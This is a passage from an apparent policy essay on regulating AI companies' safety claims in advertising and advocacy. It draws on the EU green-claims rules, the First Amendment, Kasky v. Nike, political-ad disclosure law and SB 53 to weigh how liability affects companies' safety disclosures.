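| No presenting a legal requirement as a special feature | No advertising a parental control that every chatbot must have |

The rule on generic claims could help parents most, because it gives companies a reason to be specific. Under the directive, a claim isn't generic if the advertisement explains it clearly and prominently in the same place, so a link to a safety page wouldn't be enough. A vendor could still write "safe" if it added something like "gave no self-harm instructions in 3,000 test conversations in September 2026".

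The rule on labels would bar the least rigorous certificates. It would require a scheme to be open to all companies on fair terms, have a procedure for withdrawing the label, and use a monitor independent of both the scheme's owner and the company. TRUSTe's early privacy seals might have been more trustworthy under these conditions, although an independent monitor can still apply criteria that are too easy.

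The official schemes that support some green claims would be hard to copy for AI safety. A company can make some generic green claims if it qualifies under a scheme such as the EU Ecolabel, which has published criteria for each type of product, but no comparable standard exists for a safe chatbot. If a government sets one too early, it could write weak tests into law, and companies would then advertise that they had passed them. Governments could sensibly start by requiring explanations and independent monitoring of labels, and leave the official standard for later.

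The directive also protects only consumers, so an exact copy would not directly help a school district buying a chatbot. A ban on words would not stop Anthropic's commercial with the burning house, which conveys its message through pictures and questions. The rules are too new to show whether green advertising has become more accurate.

The First Amendment would limit an American version. US governments can ban misleading advertising, but to restrict truthful advertising, a state would have to show that the restriction directly serves an important purpose and goes no further than necessary. A flat ban on the word "safe" would stop some vendors from truthfully calling their products safe. Requiring vendors to explain the word is easier to defend.

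### Why advocacy is harder to regulate

The First Amendment protects political speech much more strongly than advertising. The distinction matters for AI companies because they often discuss their products and public policy in the same message. *Kasky v. Nike* is the best-known attempt to draw it.

In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's Asian suppliers of mistreating workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998 under the state's consumer laws, alleging that some of Nike's statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate.

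California's Supreme Court sided with Kasky in 2002, by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had addressed them to potential customers and made factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

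Under the California test, an AI company's blog post about how carefully it tests its models could count as advertising, even if the company published it during a debate about regulation. The test covers few of the messages that AI-funded political groups pay for. An advertisement calling a candidate a "MAGA warrior", for example, contains no claim about an AI product. An influencer's attack on "AI doomers" expresses an opinion on a public question, and the company may not be the speaker. The ruling also binds only California's courts.

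A government can more easily require these messages to name their funder than punish a misleading claim. Even a disclosure requirement can lead to years of litigation. Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports that in October 2026 a judge paused an order requiring Meta to comply fully with Washington state's disclosure law for political advertising while the company asked the US Supreme Court to hear its challenge. A disclosure law also has to identify who funded the group that placed the message, not just the group itself. A reader would learn little from "Paid for by Parents for Safe AI" (an invented group) if an AI company supplied the money.

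### Does liability make companies say less about safety?

A company can avoid fines for false safety claims by making none, so its lawyers may advise it to stop publishing test results, warnings and plans. The public would then know less. Nike did something similar after the California ruling, when it withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and limited its public appearances in the state. But in 2005 it published a new report, along with a list of the factories that made its products.

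If a vendor drops the slogan "safe for teenagers" because it has no evidence for it, parents lose nothing of value. The rule does damage when it also keeps vendors with good products from making such claims.

A good rule would have to reduce safety claims from unsafe vendors by a larger proportion than claims from safe ones. In the school's example, the vendor's claim was weak evidence because 95% of safe vendors and 85% of unsafe ones would make it. Suppose a new law cuts those shares to 60% and 20%. Out of 1,000 vendors, 180 safe ones and 140 unsafe ones would then make the claim, so it would raise the school's estimate that the vendor is safe from 30% to 56%. However, 120 safe vendors would make no claim, and the school would put the chance that a silent vendor is safe at only 18%. If the law instead halved both of the original shares, there would be fewer claims, but each would be as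 uninformative as before.

Penalties should therefore be heavier for unsafe vendors than for safe ones that make honest mistakes. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith is an attempt to do this. Requiring evidence in advance also helps, since a vendor that has done the tests has less to fear.

A company can also get into legal trouble by staying silent. US deception law covers important omissions, and the jurors in New Mexico's child-safety case found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Governments can also require companies to publish information, as California does with safety frameworks, though a company can comply with pages of vague text.

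The objection is stronger for warnings. The nonprofits' suit uses companies' warnings as evidence about their conduct, which gives companies a reason to stop admitting danger. Repealing every rule against false claims wouldn't change that. US courts partly solve a similar problem by generally not letting plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. A legislature could give similar protection to test results that a company publishes promptly. This would make it harder for injured people to prove what the company knew, so the protection should cover only the publication, not the internal records behind it.

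A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty under SB 53, and the easiest way to avoid one is to promise less. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law played a part. A legislature could remove this incentive by setting minimum requirements for every framework, but it would first have to decide what adequate safety is.
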